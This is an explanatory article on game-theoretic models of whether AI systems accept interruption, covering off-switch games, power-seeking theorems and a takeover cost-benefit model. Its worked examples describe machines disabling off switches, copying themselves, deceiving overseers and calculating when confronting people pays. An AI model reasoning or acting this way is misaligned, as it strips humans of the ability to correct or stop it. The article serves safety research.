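# Game-theoretic models of AI-human interaction and whether AI systems accept interruption

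## The shutdown problem and the kinds of game used to model it

The shutdown problem, which comes from AI safety research, is the problem of building a machine that lets people turn it off. It concerns machines that pursue an objective by predicting where their possible actions would lead and taking the one that best achieves it. Interruption means any human act that stops, corrects or shuts down such a machine before it has done what it would otherwise do. Pressing an off switch is the simplest case, and theorists mostly use it to represent the others.

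A person who wants to switch off a machine has to consider what it might do, and the machine's best action depends on what she is likely to do. Game theory is the mathematics of such situations. Once someone has written down a machine's objective, they can use game theory to work out whether the machine gains or loses by not interfering with its off switch, but game theory cannot reveal what a particular machine's objective is.

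### Why having a switch does not settle the matter

Alan Turing mentioned the off switch in a BBC radio talk in May 1951. A machine that can think might think better than people do, he said, and even if people kept such machines subservient, for instance "by turning off the power at strategic moments", the species ought to feel humbled. The switch comes in as a concession, and Turing did not argue in that passage that it would fail. He was gloomier in another talk of the same year. Stuart Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, quotes him there as expecting machines to take control at some stage. (Russell is a computer scientist at Berkeley, and much of the modern argument is his.)

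Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, pointed out in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* that people may react too slowly to stop a machine in time. For example, a driver whose brakes work may react to what she sees but stop the car only after it has hit the wall. A quicker operator or a slower machine would ease this problem.

Steve Omohundro, of Self-Aware Systems in Palo Alto, raised a different difficulty, which is that a machine may have its own reasons to resist shutdown. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain tendencies, including self-protection, unless their designers explicitly counteract them. His example, from a talk published as a transcript (Omohundro, 2009, *AGI-08 Talk*), is a robot whose objective is to play and win chess games. The robot can predict the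 effects of its actions, and it predicts that it would play no chess without power. Any action that leads to a shutdown therefore scores very low by the robot's own objective, and an action that prevents the shutdown scores higher, even though nobody has programmed the robot to fear death. The same reasoning applies to almost any other objective, because a machine usually has to be working to pursue it.

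Suppose the robot expects to win 100 more games if it keeps running, and there is a 30% chance that someone will switch it off before it wins any of them. Leaving the switch alone is then worth 70 games on average. If disabling the switch takes the time needed to win one game, disabling it is worth 99. If it takes the time needed to win 40 games, disabling it is worth only 60, and the robot does better to leave the switch alone. In Omohundro's argument, then, the machine has a reason to resist being switched off, but other considerations can outweigh it. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) reports that adults at his lectures had stood up and screamed at him over the argument, and that it is short enough for his nine-year-old nephew to have explained it to friends.

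Russell replaced the chess example with a robot whose sole objective is to fetch coffee. In *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, published in Scientific American in June 2016, he wrote that such a robot has a strong incentive to disable its own off switch, and perhaps to kill anyone who might interfere. Russell (2017) shortened this to "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead" on his workshop slides, and people have repeated the line ever since.

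Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, disagrees. He holds that AI systems will have no instinct for self-preservation unless people build one in. Russell replies in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* that the machine needs no instinct, since staying on is a subgoal of whatever objective people do build in. Russell's logic seems right, at least for a machine that plans towards an objective and takes its own switch into account. He adds that people can no more "just switch it off" than they can beat AlphaGo, the champion Go program, just by putting stones on the right squares. That comparison assumes a machine far cleverer than its operators, whereas the chess robot's calculation requires only that the robot know about the switch and have some way of getting at it.

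*The Fantasies Around Basic AI Drives* (2018), from Responsible Intelligent Systems at Utrecht University, questions whether a machine's plans would take its own off switch into account. It argues that a chess program's goals have no meaning outside the space of possibilities that its designers gave it to search. The program searches over chess moves, and guarding a power cord is not a chess move, however much computing power the program gets. This is true of ordinary chess programs, but the objection is much weaker for a machine whose model of the world includes the room, the cord and the person walking towards it. An AI system that can run commands on its own computer is closer to that machine than to the chess program.

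Some exceptions also depend on the machine's objective. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* describes two machines with the same goal, where the weaker one may do best by destroying itself to make way for the stronger, and a machine whose goal is to use as few resources as possible. These objectives or circumstances are odd, but they show that the claim covers most goals, not all of them.

### What "accepting interruption" can mean

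"Accepting interruption" can mean several things, and a machine can accept interruption in one sense but not in another.

The simplest requirement is that the machine stops when someone presses the switch. But a machine can meet this requirement and still act beforehand to ensure that it receives few presses. Designers therefore also require that it not block the switch, most obviously by cutting the wire. Omohundro's chess robot would also break into other machines and copy itself onto them, so switching off the original would achieve nothing because the copies would keep running.

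Designers also have to worry about the opposite failure, in which the machine causes someone to press the switch. Suppose they try to stop the chess robot from resisting shutdown by crediting it with 120 won games whenever someone shuts it down. The robot now scores higher if it is shut down than if it keeps playing, and the quickest way to earn the 120 wins may be to behave so alarmingly that someone presses the switch.

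A machine can also leave the switch alone and manipulate the person instead. It might withhold a fact that would have made her press the switch, or write her a flattering progress report. Manipulation can also be slow. Russell worries about a machine that subtly alters people's surroundings until their preferences drift towards ones that are easier to satisfy. People changed in this way would no longer want to press the switch.

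Researchers call a machine corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down, without blocking or manipulating them. Not blocking is the easiest of these requirements to model as a choice between actions, and most game models start with it. A result about blocking does not automatically apply to manipulation.

### Players, payoffs and equilibrium

A game in the technical sense has players, who make choices, and payoffs, numbers that measure how good each outcome is for each player. When a player is unsure of the outcome, theorists use the expected value. They multiply the payoff of each possible outcome by its probability and add the results. The 70 games above were an expected value, 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 0.

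The traditional justification for describing a machine with numbers of this kind comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who showed in the 1940s that an agent whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions acts as if it were maximising the expected value of some payoff, which economists call utility. One condition is that preferences cannot be circular. Omohundro gives the example of someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and so keeps travelling round the loop, using time and energy without ending up better off. He expects self-improving machines to find and remove such flaws in themselves, but this forecast about advanced machines does not show that any existing system assigns a number to every outcome. The models can be informative about a system only to the extent that payoffs describe its choices reasonably well.

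A player's best response is the choice that gives them the highest expected payoff, given what the other players do. A Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash, is a set of choices in which every player is making a best response to the others, so no player gains by changing only their own choice. An equilibrium is not necessarily good for anyone.

### Zero-sum, shared-payoff and mixed-motive games

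The same situation can produce three different games, depending on the payoffs. Suppose a machine has to pass through one of two checkpoints, A or B, and a human inspector can stand at only one. Each chooses without seeing the other's choice. If they meet, she can inspect the machine and stop it if necessary. Each table lists the human's payoff first and the machine's second.

In a zero-sum game, one player gains whatever the other loses. Here the machine gains if it evades the inspector and loses if she catches it.

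| Zero-sum | Machine takes A | Machine takes B |
|---|---|---|
| Human stands at A | +1, −1 | −1, +1 |
| Human stands at B | −1, +1 | +1, −1 |

No pair of definite choices is an equilibrium. If she always stands at A, the machine takes B, so she should move to B, but then the machine should take A, and so on. In the only equilibrium, both choose between A and B at random with equal probability, and the expected payoff is 0. The mathematician Pierre Rémond de Montmort noticed early in the eighteenth century that a rational player may have to act randomly to avoid being predicted.

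In a shared-payoff game, both players receive the same payoff in every outcome. Suppose the machine, too, does better when an inspection takes place, and that the equipment at A is better.

| Shared payoff | Machine takes A | Machine takes B |
|---|---|---|
| Human stands at A | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Human stands at B | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

With shared payoffs, the machine no longer has a reason to avoid the human, but the two can still fail to coordinate. They can choose different options, or they can both settle on the worse one. If both habitually choose B, neither gains by switching to A alone, even though both would be better off if they switched together.

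In a mixed-motive game, the players' interests partly align and partly conflict. For example, both players might lose out if no inspection happens, but the human gets a higher payoff from a thorough inspection at A, and the machine gets a higher payoff from a quick one at B.

| Mixed motive | Machine takes A | Machine takes B |
|---|---|---|
| Human stands at A | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Human stands at B | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

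Meeting at A and meeting at B are both equilibria, and the players disagree about which is better. The payoff table alone does not determine which equilibrium they will reach, but a rule, a promise or a record of past dealings might.

### A machine, a human and a trip

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) include the off switch in a game between a human and a machine. The machine moves first and has three choices. It can bypass the human by acting at once, leaving her no chance to stop it. It can defer by telling her what it proposes to do and waiting for her to allow or stop it. Or it can switch itself off.

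For example, a machine that manages a woman's travel proposes to book her a non-refundable trip. U is the value of that action to her, counting a switched-off machine as 0. With probability 0.6 the trip suits her and U is +10. With probability 0.4 it does not and U is −8. The average is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 8 = 2.8. She knows whether the trip suits her, but the machine may know only the odds, because the model assumes that people cannot simply write their preferences down correctly and give them to the machine. Her payoffs are as follows.

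| Machine's choice | She presses the switch | She does not press it |
|---|---|---|
| Bypass: book at once | U | U |
| Defer: propose and wait | 0 | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

The two entries in the top row are the same because the trip is already booked by the time she presses anything. Her decision makes a difference only in the middle row.

The table leaves out the machine's payoffs, which determine the kind of game. If they are the same as the human's, the game has shared payoffs. If they are the human's with the signs reversed, the game is zero-sum. If they are the human's plus a bonus for the machine whenever the booking goes through, the motives are mixed. In every case, the aim is to calculate the machine's incentive to defer, Δ, which is its expected payoff from waiting minus the expected payoff of its best alternative. The machine does better by letting the human decide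 when Δ is positive, and by bypassing her or switching itself off when Δ is negative.

Researchers disagree about which payoffs the machine will have or should have. If its payoffs are opposed to the human's, interruption is a contest, the "global chess match" that Russell warned of in Scientific American, and people keep control only while they can win. If the payoffs are shared, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose, a machine that is unsure what the human wants has a reason to keep its off switch working, which they prove for a human who always decides rationally. If the payoffs partly conflict, whether the machine accepts interruption depends on what each side can offer the other. A fourth position, which goes back to a 2015 paper on corrigibility by Nate Soares and colleagues, is that designers should build acceptance of interruption directly into the machine's preferences, whatever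 the game.

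## Opposed payoffs: interruption as a contest

If a machine gains exactly what the human loses, the two are in a contest over the off switch, and the machine has no reason to let the human decide. Nobody would build such a machine on purpose, but it is still worth analysing because a safeguard that holds against a determined opponent should also hold against a machine that is merely careless or mistaken. The analysis is also useful because a machine with no ill will towards people can still come into conflict with them over whether it stays on.

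### The trip with opposed payoffs

If the machine that manages a woman's travel instead has a payoff of −U, a trip worth +10 to her is worth −10 to the machine, and a trip worth −8 to her is worth +8 to it. This illustration uses the three choices in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' game but is not a result from their paper.

Suppose the machine has only the probabilities, 0.6 that the trip suits her and 0.4 that it does not. Booking at once gives it an average payoff of 0.6 × (−10) + 0.4 × 8 = −2.8. If it defers, she allows the trip when it suits her, which gives the machine −10, and stops it otherwise, which gives the machine 0, so deferring is worth 0.6 × (−10) = −6 on average. Switching itself off is worth 0, so the machine does that, and its incentive to defer, Δ, is −6 − 0 = −6.

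A machine that always switches itself off is useless to her, but at least it does no harm. This changes once it knows U.

| Machine's choice | It knows only the odds | It knows the trip suits her | It knows the trip does not suit her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypass: book at once | −2.8 | −10 | +8 |
| Defer: propose and wait | −6 | −10 | 0 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The informed machine switches itself off when the trip suits her, so she gets nothing. When the trip does not suit her, it books at once, bypassing her in the one case where she would have pressed the switch. On average, it gains 0.4 × 8 = 3.2 and she loses the same amount.

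Other numbers would give the same pattern. A rational human who knows U allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so she receives the larger of U and 0. The machine then receives the smaller of −U and 0. But −U is what it would get by bypassing her, and 0 is what it would get by switching itself off. For every value of U, then, deferring gives the machine whichever of those two payoffs is worse. Averaging over its uncertainty gives

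Δ = E[min(−U, 0)] − max(−E[U], 0) ≤ 0,

where E means the expected value. Δ reaches 0 only if the action is certain to be worth exactly nothing to her. Her choice always goes against the machine, so it never does better by leaving the choice to her.

The proof assumes that she chooses correctly. If she picked the wrong option with the same probability e on every trip, deferring would be worth −6 + 9.2e to the machine that knows only the odds. It would wait for her decision if she was wrong more than about 65% of the time. An opposed machine may therefore defer to someone it has deceived, so an observer who sees only that it waits for permission learns little about its payoffs.

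### Conflict without hostile goals

Unlike the machine above, which is hostile by design, Omohundro's chess robot resists shutdown only because it cannot win games while it is off. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) turned that informal argument into theorems in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*.

Turner and his co-authors used the Markov decision process, a standard model of choice over time. It consists of a set of states, actions that lead from one state to another (sometimes with an element of chance), and a reward for being in each state. A policy picks an action in every state, and an optimal policy earns the most reward. The team fixed the states and actions, left the rewards open, and asked which actions would be optimal under most ways of assigning the rewards.

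"Most" is defined here by shuffling rewards among states. One action tends to be optimal over another if, for any initial assignment of rewards to states, it does at least as well in at least half of the possible shuffles of those same rewards.

Suppose a machine can end up permanently in one of four states, one where it is off and three where it is running. It maximizes its long-run average reward, so it goes to the state with the highest reward. The rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be assigned to these states in 24 ways, and the off state gets the 4 in only 6 of them. In the other 18, the optimal policy avoids shutdown, although none of the rewards has anything to do with survival. With 100 running states instead of three, shutdown would be optimal in only 1 of every 101 assignments.

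The proofs use a similar swap. For every assignment of rewards that favours the action with fewer options, there is a matching one, with some of the rewards exchanged, that favours the action with more options. So at most half of the assignments can favour the action with fewer options.

Turner and colleagues have two main results of this kind. The first holds however much the machine cares about the future, but it requires a strict symmetry in which the futures open after one action include a copy of those open after the other. The second makes weaker assumptions about the environment but applies only to a machine that maximises long-run average reward. It implies that such a machine tends not to end up in any single state it cannot leave, which is how designers often model shutdown. In their Pac-Man example, if moving left leads straight into a ghost, most reward functions make it optimal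 to go elsewhere, even though most of them don't resemble the game's usual score.

They also define power as the reward a machine could expect to earn from a given state, averaged over a range of possible goals. If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the off state has power 1/2. A state from which the machine can choose between two permanent states has power 2/3, because the better of two random draws averages 2/3. The action that leads to more power is usually more likely to be optimal, but not always. In one example, one action leads to a state with power 3/4 and the other to a state with power 2/3, yet the first is optimal with probability only 1/3.

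These theorems concern optimal policies in finite environments that the machine can observe fully, whereas trained systems are rarely optimal and most real tasks hide part of the environment. The theorems also give every shuffle of the rewards the same weight, although designers try to choose rewards that lead to good behaviour. Most possible goals may therefore favour avoiding shutdown even if the one a careful designer picks does not. Turner and his co-authors acknowledge these limits, and add that they do not yet understand when a machine that seeks power takes it away from anyone else. That last gap matters most for a contest, because a machine can keep its options open without harming anyone, as it does when it avoids a ghost in Pac-Man.

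### What a machine would give up to escape the switch

To get from a general tendency to an actual fight, one has to compare what a machine expects to gain from a confrontation with what the confrontation would cost it. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, a preprint by a single author, makes this comparison with a simple model. (AGI is short for artificial general intelligence.)

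The machine earns a reward r at every time step while it runs. It multiplies a reward t steps away by γ^t, where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. A machine with γ close to 1 is patient. At each step, people shut it down for good with probability p. If the machine accepts this risk, its expected total is

r / (1 − γ(1 − p)).

Alternatively, it can confront people by disabling the switch or otherwise taking control. It pays a one-off cost C, earns nothing during that step, and then collects r for ever, with no risk of shutdown. This is worth

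γr / (1 − γ) − C.

With γ = 0.99 and a 1% chance of shutdown per step, staying under human control is worth about 50.25r and confrontation is worth 99r − C. The machine therefore does better to confront people and get rid of the switch whenever C is below 48.75r, or nearly 49 steps' worth of reward. The small risk matters this much because it recurs at every step, which cuts the value of staying under control to about half of the 100r it would be worth without the risk.

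A less patient machine has much less to gain from confrontation. With γ = 0.9 and a 10% chance of shutdown per step, it would confront people only if C were below about 3.7r. With γ = 0.5 and a 50% chance per step, it would not confront anyone even if C were zero, because it values the reward it would miss during the confrontation more than its safety afterwards. Making machines less patient is awkward for designers, though, because a machine needs to give weight to distant rewards to carry out long projects.

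Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds, and the result depends heavily on this. Suppose instead that an attempt can fail, and that failure leads to immediate shutdown. Even with C at zero, the machine in the first example would then need a success rate above 50.25/99, or about 51%, for confrontation to be the better choice. With C at 20r, it would need about 71%. A reliable way to stop takeovers would therefore change the machine's decision without changing its goals.

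Saklakov next lets the human respond. She can trust the machine or shut it down first, and the machine can cooperate or fight. He claims that no stable peaceful equilibrium exists if the machine's gain from fighting is at least as large as its cost. He reasons that such a machine would fight if she trusted it, so she does better to shut it down first. If the machine would lose on balance by fighting, as the impatient machine above would even when C is zero, trust and cooperation can be an equilibrium.

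The central step is sound when the machine strictly gains by fighting, because cooperation is then not its best response to trust. At an exact tie, the claim fails under the ordinary definition of a Nash equilibrium, since the machine cannot gain by switching from cooperation to fighting. It is also unclear that open conflict must follow, because Saklakov describes most of the payoffs only in words, such as "low" and "very low". If a machine about to be shut down does worse by fighting than by giving in, it should give in. But the human has no reason to shut down a machine that gives in, and once the human trusts it again, it should fight. No pair of definite choices is then stable, as in the zero-sum checkpoint game.

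Saklakov also cites Turner and his co-authors as showing that an optimal machine avoids shutdown for almost all reward functions, but their theorems guarantee only that it does so for at least half of the shuffles. His model does show that a patient machine whose goal has nothing to do with people can have a strong reason to fight them if it expects to win and to lose little by fighting.

### Human override as a cost to any goal

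Someone could answer an argument that most goals lead to conflict by saying that designers will choose a goal that doesn't. In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) tries to rule out this reply by deriving the conflict from people's ability to intervene, rather than from how many goals produce it.

Suppose the machine would expect to achieve an amount X of its goal if nobody ever intervened, and to lose an amount L of that if people did. If people intervene with probability v, the machine expects to achieve X − vL. For the chess robot, X was 100 games, v was 0.3 and L was 100 games, so the switch reduced its expected total by 30 games. Whatever the goal is, the machine expects to achieve more of it if v is lower and nothing else changes.

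As Clark concedes, the conclusion follows almost immediately from the conditions, so the dispute is about the conditions. The goal must take time and require the machine to keep running. Achieving it must not consist in people existing and doing well. The machine must also treat the goal as settled, which in Clark's sense means that it assigns no value to human intervention as a way to correct the goal or its own mistakes in pursuing it.

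If this last condition fails, the conclusion can reverse. Suppose the robot's software has a fault that will lose it 60 games, and the operator is likely to notice and switch the robot off for an hour to repair it. Her ability to intervene now raises the number of games the robot expects to win. The robot can be certain that it wants to win at chess and still benefit from the switch, provided it knows that it makes mistakes. It is therefore an exaggeration to say that human override hinders any goal, though it does hinder a machine that believes it has nothing to learn from being stopped.

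Clark's argument avoids one objection to theorems about typical goals. He reports that the philosopher Gallow found that randomly chosen desires only bias an agent towards certain choices, and give no better than even odds that it will act to promote its own survival. That finding matters when guessing what an unknown machine wants, but not when a machine is already known to need more time to reach a settled goal, because shutdown would leave it with less of what it is pursuing.

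Some goals that mention people still meet the second condition. A world without people would perfectly satisfy "minimise human suffering", for example. A goal that requires people to flourish gives the machine no reason to get rid of them. But Clark argues that a machine with such a goal can have a reason to make its overseers less likely to step in, for instance by controlling what they see, unless its goal also gives weight to people's informed control over it. A kindly machine that thinks it knows best would fit this description, and it illustrates conflict without hostility better than a robot that cares only about chess.

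The argument does not estimate the size of vL. Hardware failures and power cuts also reduce what a machine can expect to achieve, and vL may be tiny for a machine that gives people little cause to intervene. A positive vL also does not determine how the machine will act. Any attempt to escape the switch may lose the machine more than tolerating it would, and Saklakov's calculation shows how much depends on the loss from attempting escape.

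Clark also checked whether AI models could reach the conclusion from the premises alone. In a pilot, none of eight models met his preregistered criterion, because it required them to say explicitly that the goal's content made no difference. He then revised the criterion, reworded one premise, and asked each model up to ten times, for 79 answers in all. Six of the eight derived the full argument in more than half of their answers, as scored by a single AI model. The premises included the condition that intervention has no corrective value, so the result mainly confirms that the argument is easy to follow. It is not evidence that any of these models would resist an interruption.

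### Why anyone would play against an opponent

An obvious objection to modelling the interaction as zero-sum is that people would do best never to build a machine whose payoffs were the reverse of theirs. In the travel example, the woman loses 3.2 on average with the informed machine and nothing without a machine. The uninformed machine only switches itself off, so she gains nothing from it. No sensible person would enter such a game, so it seems a poor guide to machines that people are eager to use.

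This is a good objection to zero-sum payoffs as a description. Even the machines in Turner's, Saklakov's and Clark's arguments lose nothing when people prosper, so long as nobody switches them off, so their payoffs conflict with people's only in part. But designers who do not know a machine's payoffs can still use the zero-sum game as a worst-case assumption, to work out how badly things could go.

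Minimax planning formalizes this idea. The planner finds the worst result each option could lead to and picks the option whose worst result is least bad. The inspector in the checkpoint game plans this way when she chooses between A and B at random. She secures an average payoff of 0 whatever the machine does, without needing to know its motives.

The woman with the travel machine can reason similarly before she installs it. Suppose the machine will know U, but she cannot tell whether its payoffs match hers or oppose them. She can do without it, install it and let it book immediately, or install it and require her approval before any booking goes through. Her expected payoffs are as follows.

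| Her option | Machine shares her payoffs | Machine has opposed payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| No machine | 0 | 0 |
| Machine that can book at once | 6 | −3.2 |
| Machine that needs her approval | 6 | 0 |

A machine on her side gives her 0.6 × 10 = 6 whether or not it needs her approval, because it arranges the good trips and drops the bad ones. An opposed machine gives her −3.2 if it can book at once, but if it needs her approval, it can do no better than switch itself off. Minimax planning therefore rules out the machine that can book at once. The one that needs her approval has the same worst case as having no machine and a better best case, so she has a reason to install it even though it might be opposed to her.

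The objection is still partly right, because minimax planning would rule out installing the machine if she had no way to make it wait. The 0 in the bottom row also depends on the machine being unable to evade the approval step or mislead her about the trip. Clark notes that some researchers design oversight to remain effective even against a machine that is trying to undermine it.

Whether this caution is sensible depends on the stakes. If she could estimate the probability that the machine is opposed to her, she could compare average outcomes instead of planning for the worst case. The machine that can book at once would then be better than no machine as long as that probability was below about 65%. If she lost 800 from a bad trip instead of 8, the limit would fall to about 2%. Planning for the worst case is easier to defend when the possible harm is very large and nobody can confidently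 say how likely an opposed machine is, but it would usually be excessive for a machine that books holidays.

Treating a machine as an opponent can also give it more reason to act like one. In Saklakov's model with γ = 0.99, a machine that faces a 1% chance of shutdown per step would accept a loss of up to 48.75r to escape. If nervous operators raised that chance to 5%, it would accept about 82r, and if they cut it to 0.1%, only about 8r. Operators could not simply promise to leave the switch alone, because they might need it. Judging by these figures, though, both sides could gain by bargaining over when people will use it.

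## Shared payoffs: the machine wants what the human wants

If a machine receives whatever payoff a competent human receives, her choice benefits it too, so it has a reason to let her control the off switch. It would never gain by letting her decide if their payoffs were opposed, because her choice would always go against it. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell developed this position at Berkeley in 2016. They propose that designers build machines whose only payoff is the human's and which start out unsure what it is.

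### Why a fixed objective gives the wrong incentives

Russell calls the usual way of building AI systems the "standard model": people write down an objective, and the machine searches for the actions that best achieve it. This works for chess, where everyone agrees on what counts as winning. For other tasks, Russell argues, people can rarely state their objectives completely and correctly, as in stories where someone granted three wishes by a genie uses the third to undo the first two.

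*The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives general conditions under which optimising any fixed but incomplete description of a person's preferences leads to arbitrarily large losses for that person. The losses arise because the things the description includes and the things it omits draw on shared resources. If a travel machine's objective mentions only price and flight time, for example, it will sacrifice sleep, legroom and a safe connection to save a few more minutes, since its objective gives them no weight.

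A machine with a fixed objective also has no reason to wait for a human to decide whether to switch it off. Suppose designers give the travel machine a reward of 2.8 for booking the trip and a fixed reward for being off, and the machine treats a press of the switch as a chance event. If being off earns less than 2.8, the machine does best to book at once. If being off earns more, it does best to switch itself off. Waiting earns it an average of the two rewards, which is never more than the larger one. In the lecture slides *The Off Switch*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues conclude that almost any fixed reward makes such a machine either dangerous or useless. People install a switch because they do not yet know whether they will want to use it, but a fixed reward forces them to decide in advance.

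Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* holds that machines are beneficial to the extent that their actions can be expected to achieve people's objectives, according to *Summary of Stuart Russell's new book, Human Compatible*. The book sets out three principles for building such machines. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, it is initially uncertain what they are, and it learns about them from human behaviour, including commands, requests and even inaction. Pressing an off switch is also behaviour, so a machine built on these principles would treat a press as evidence about what the person wants.

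### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

The mathematical version of this proposal came before the book. Its name refers to inverse reinforcement learning, a method for inferring someone's goals from their behaviour. *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, a retrospective by a researcher who worked on early assistance games, describes a naive plan, discussed at the time, to infer human values from a huge record of behaviour, such as the internet, and then train an AI system to maximise them.

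*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) points out two flaws in having a robot infer a person's reward function and adopt it as its own. A robot that watches a person make coffee every morning might end up wanting coffee for itself, when it should want the person to have coffee. The method also assumes that the person acts as efficiently as they would with no robot there. Someone making coffee efficiently won't show the robot where the spare packets are, though they would if they were teaching it.

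Their alternative is a game in which a human and a robot act in the same environment. A parameter, θ, summarises everything about the human's preferences that affects the reward.

1. Chance draws a starting state and a value of θ from a distribution that both players know. The human sees θ and the robot does not.
2. Both players see the current state, and each chooses an action.
3. Both receive the same reward, which depends on the state, the two actions and θ. Each sees what the other did.
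4. The state changes, partly by chance, and the players choose again.

The reward counts as the robot's payoff, but the robot cannot observe the amount, so it has to infer from the human's actions what she values. Researchers now call games of this kind assistance games.

In the team's example, the two players make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, and the robot initially considers every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. The human goes first and makes two items. The robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she ignored the robot, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. But two staples would lead the robot to make 90 more, worth 45.9 to her, whereas one of each would lead it to make 50 of each, worth 50. By making one of each, she loses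 0.02 on her own turn and gains 4.1 on the robot's. In the best equilibrium, she makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55.

The human teaches and the robot learns because the robot's later actions affect a payoff they share; neither gets a separate bonus for doing so. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors tested this in a simulation where a program playing the human steered a robot around a grid, and the robot then continued alone. Across 500 randomly chosen reward functions, demonstrations designed to be instructive gave better results than demonstrations that simply collected as much reward as possible. This is evidence that teaching helps in the model, but the experiment didn't test how well real people would teach.

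Shared payoffs do not rule out misunderstandings. The robot can interpret one paperclip and one staple as a near tie only if it knows how the human chooses what to make. In the formal statement of the game in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), the robot's conclusions depend on the human's whole strategy as well as on the action it has just seen. In a related game, Hadfield-Menell found that a human and robot who use actions purely as signals can learn as well as possible, but can do arbitrarily badly if the robot decodes the signals differently from how the human encodes them. Similarly, a human could press an off switch to say "wait a minute", and the machine could conclude that she dislikes the trip.

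Solving these games takes a lot of computation, although it helps that the human's only private information is θ. This means the best pair of strategies needs to depend only on the current state and the robot's beliefs about θ. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) uses the fact that the human knows everything relevant to reduce the computation by an exponential factor, and its method does not require her to be perfectly rational. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) presents the first provably efficient algorithms for learning to play such games over many rounds. These algorithms guarantee an average payoff that approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best joint strategy's payoff.

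### The off-switch game with shared payoffs

The off-switch game is a very small assistance game in which the machine is uncertain about U, the value of its proposed action to the human. The machine has the same three choices as before, but both players receive U if the action goes ahead and 0 if it does not.

For the travel machine, the payoffs to both players are as follows, assuming that the woman chooses correctly.

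| Machine's choice | Trip suits her (probability 0.6) | Trip does not suit her (probability 0.4) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypass: book at once | +10 | −8 | 2.8 |
| Defer: propose and wait | +10 (she allows it) | 0 (she stops it) | 6 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Deferring is worth 6 and the best alternative is worth 2.8, so the machine's incentive to defer, Δ, is 3.2. With opposed payoffs, Δ was −6 for the same woman and trip.

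To see whether this holds for other numbers, let π(U) be the probability that she lets an action worth U go ahead. Deferring then has an expected payoff of E[π(U)U], and the best alternative is worth whichever is larger, E[U] or 0. So

Δ = E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0).

Subtracting the larger of two numbers is the same as taking the smaller of the two differences, which gives

Δ = min(E[−U(1 − π(U))], E[π(U)U]).

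The first term is what the machine gains by deferring to the human instead of bypassing her, which is the harm she prevents minus any benefit she blocks. The second is what it gains by deferring instead of switching itself off.

A rational human who knows U lets the action go ahead when U is at least 0 and stops it otherwise. The first term then counts only harmful actions and the second only beneficial ones:

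Δ = min(E[max(−U, 0)], E[max(U, 0)]) ≥ 0.

Neither average can be negative, so Δ cannot be negative either. If the machine thinks the action might help and might harm, both averages are positive and so is Δ. This is Theorem 1 of the off-switch paper. In the example, the averages are 0.4 × 8 = 3.2 and 0.6 × 10 = 6, and Δ is the smaller, 3.2.

The theorem holds even for a very confident machine, but the incentive can become tiny. If the travel machine were 99% sure that the trip suited her, Δ would be only 0.01 × 8 = 0.08. That is enough here because the model includes no penalty for waiting.

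For Δ to be positive, the machine must also be unsure whether the action is good for her at all. Suppose the trip is worth +4 with probability 0.6 and +1 with probability 0.4. The average is still 2.8, but she would never stop the booking, so Δ is 0. When the machine's beliefs about U follow a bell curve, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume in their plots, Δ rises as the curve gets wider and falls as its centre moves away from 0.

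A machine can also be unsure of U even when it knows the woman's tastes perfectly. It might know that she loves Lisbon in May but not that her sister is getting married that weekend.

### Why her answer counts as information

Theorem 1 is closely related to an older result in decision theory, that free information never lowers the expected payoff of someone who uses it rationally, since they can always ignore it. If the travel machine had free information about whether the trip suited her, it would book only the good trips and get 6 on average, compared with 2.8 without the information. The information is worth the difference, 3.2, which equals Δ. By deferring, the machine benefits from what she knows without having to learn her reasons.

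The incentive therefore also depends on her decision giving the machine information it can't get elsewhere. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors acknowledge that their model makes her decision the only source of information about U. If the machine could learn the same thing from her diary, it could disable the switch, read the diary and then decide whether to book. It would still get 6, so it would have no reason to prefer waiting for her.

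The argument also requires the human to choose according to her own payoffs. Suppose lightning switches the machine off with probability q while it waits, regardless of the trip's value. Waiting is then worth (1 − q)E[U], which lies between E[U] and 0, so it can't exceed the larger of the two. For the travel machine, a 40% chance of lightning makes waiting worth 0.6 × 2.8 = 1.68, and Δ is −1.12. The woman also stops 40% of trips, but waiting for her is worth 6 because she stops only the bad ones. A machine that models her as a source of random shutdowns will therefore try to avoid waiting for her, even if its payoffs are the same as hers.

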